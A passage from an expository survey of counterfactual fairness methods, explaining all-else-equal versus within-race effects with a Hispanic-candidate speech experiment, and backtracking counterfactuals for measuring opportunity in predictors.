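Names also signal more than race. In ratings that Leavitt uses, people judged the name Josué markedly more foreign, slightly more working-class and less Republican than typical white names. A gap between two names could therefore reflect assumptions about class or nationality. A swap may also have little effect because a school, club or address elsewhere in the résumé still signals the original group. A tester could check for this by asking the model to guess the applicant's group from each version, although the model's guesses and ratings may depend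 on different words.

### From all else equal to within race

Leavitt's main claim is that holding everything else equal is a choice, and that a randomized experiment does not require it. Let h(a, x) be the average response of decision-makers to a file with group a and other features x. The all-else-equal effect compares files with the same features and averages the differences with one set of weights, ρ:

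Σₓ [h(1, x) − h(0, x)] ρ(x).

The within-race effect gives each group its own weights, q₁ and q₀, which reflect how common the features are in that group:

Σₓ h(1, x) q₁(x) − Σₓ h(0, x) q₀(x).

Mixed effects lie between these. They hold some features fixed and let others vary. In a study of police use of force, for example, a researcher might hold fixed whether a civilian openly carries a weapon but let dress and neighborhood vary as they do within each group. This resembles path-dependent fairness, except that it averages over files instead of following one person.

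One experiment can estimate all of these effects. Each decision-maker must have the same chance of receiving any given file, and every file with positive weight must have some chance of appearing. Race does not have to be independent of the other features in the files, but researchers usually make it so. Leavitt argues that in doing this they choose the all-else-equal effect without defending the choice.

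He demonstrates the difference with a 2024 campaign experiment by Zárate and colleagues. Hispanic adults in the United States heard a speech by a fictitious state representative, either Josh Martin, whom the text described as white, or Josué Martínez, described as Latino. One actor recorded every speech. Some versions were entirely in English, and others included two sentences of Spanish in either an American or a native accent. Respondents then rated the candidate on a scale from 0 to 1.

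Leavitt took his weights from candidates for the House of Representatives who ran Spanish-language advertisements between 2010 and 2018. The table covers the two Spanish versions.

| | American accent | Native accent |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the Anglo candidate | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Rating of the Hispanic candidate | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Weight for Anglo candidates | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Weight for Hispanic candidates | 0.17 | 0.83 |
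| Common weight | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The all-else-equal effect of being Hispanic is −0.01, with a 95 percent interval from −0.05 to 0.03, so it shows no preference for a candidate of the respondents' own ethnicity. The within-race effect is 0.10, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.15. Both calculations use the same ratings and differ only in how they weight them.

The whole within-race effect comes from accent. Respondents who cared only about accent, not ethnicity, would produce the same result, since the Anglo candidate with a native accent did as well as the Hispanic one. Leavitt calls the result a preference for Hispanic candidates as they actually campaign, which is reasonable if speaking native Spanish is part of being Hispanic. Someone who regards language as separate from ethnicity would call it a preference for native speakers.

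The null result also depends on the language of the speech. Among respondents whose perception the name and label would change, Leavitt estimates that perceiving the candidate as Hispanic raised his ratings by 0.14 (interval 0.08 to 0.20) when he spoke only English. The labels worked less well when he spoke Spanish. When he spoke it with a native accent, 35 percent of respondents took the Anglo candidate to be Hispanic, compared with 8 percent when he spoke only English.

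For a predictor with output h(a, x), Leavitt's two extremes correspond to familiar measures. The all-else-equal effect is the average result of a flip test. If q₁ and q₀ describe the actual applicants in each group, the within-race effect is the difference between the groups' average predictions, which demographic parity requires to be zero. A lender that scores people on income alone has an all-else-equal effect of zero and a within-race effect equal to the gap in average scores. Definition 5 concerns what would happen to an individual applicant in another group, which neither effect measures.

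### Keeping the group and changing the background

*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich, 2024) proposes a criterion that never changes anyone's race or sex. It uses backtracking counterfactuals, in which every causal law stays in place and a different outcome results from different starting conditions.

In the exam where X = 10A + U, an intervention that changes the first applicant's group from 0 to 1 raises her score from 60 to 70. In a backtracking counterfactual, we instead suppose that she scored 70 and infer what would explain it. She is still in group 0 and the equation still holds, so her U would have been 70 rather than 60.

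In general, the modeler first specifies how likely each alternative background U* is for someone whose actual background is U. The modeler then updates these probabilities using what is known about the person and the supposed outcome. The same equations as before then give her other features. The modeler also separates the parts of the background a person could change from the parts she could not, and U* may differ from U only in the changeable parts.

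Bynum and colleagues use this to compare opportunities. They choose a set of features, S, that represents a person's opportunity to get a particular prediction. Writing S* and Ŷ* for the counterfactual values, they require

P(S* | Ŷ* = y*, Ŷ = y, X = x, A = a) = P(S* | Ŷ* = y*)

for every possible prediction y*. In other words, the ways in which this person could have received a prediction should match those open to the population as a whole.

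The simplest example is an employer who hires everyone in the majority group but only qualified people in the minority. A minority applicant has one way to get the job, while a majority applicant can get it with or without qualifications. A related measure compares the effort applicants need to succeed. If a school accepts scores of at least 60 on the exam above, an applicant with a U of 45 needs 15 more points in group 0 but only 5 more in group 1.

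For the law school data, Bynum and colleagues used an additive model like the one behind Fair Add. They compared a predictor based on the model's residuals with a random predictor, one that used all features, and one that left out race and sex. They tested each predictor on a sample of 5,000 students, using two definitions of opportunity.

If opportunity means only the error terms, the residual predictor should satisfy the criterion when the model is right, because the errors have the same distribution in every group and the prediction depends on nothing else. When Bynum and colleagues added the exam score to the opportunity set, none of the four predictors satisfied the criterion, not even the random one. The simple exam shows why. Suppose U is evenly spread between 0 and 100 and a coin decides who gets a favorable prediction. Whatever the coin's odds, the people who get one have an average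 score of 50 in group 0 and 60 in group 1.

Bynum and colleagues conclude from a similar simulation that fairness would then require changing whatever produced the unequal qualifications. That is a sensible conclusion about schools, but a criterion that a coin flip fails does little to help choose between predictors. Leaving the exam score out avoids this problem, but it treats the gap in scores as acceptable or as something the predictor need not correct.

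Backtracking doesn't change anyone's group, so it also doesn't require knowing how one person's scores in two groups relate. It still needs a causal model to infer the error terms, and someone must decide what a person could have changed. The default version draws the changeable background afresh from the whole population, regardless of the person's actual background. In that version, if group is the only unchangeable part of the background and the rest is independent of it, everyone in a group has the same opportunities, and the individual criterion becomes a comparison between groups.
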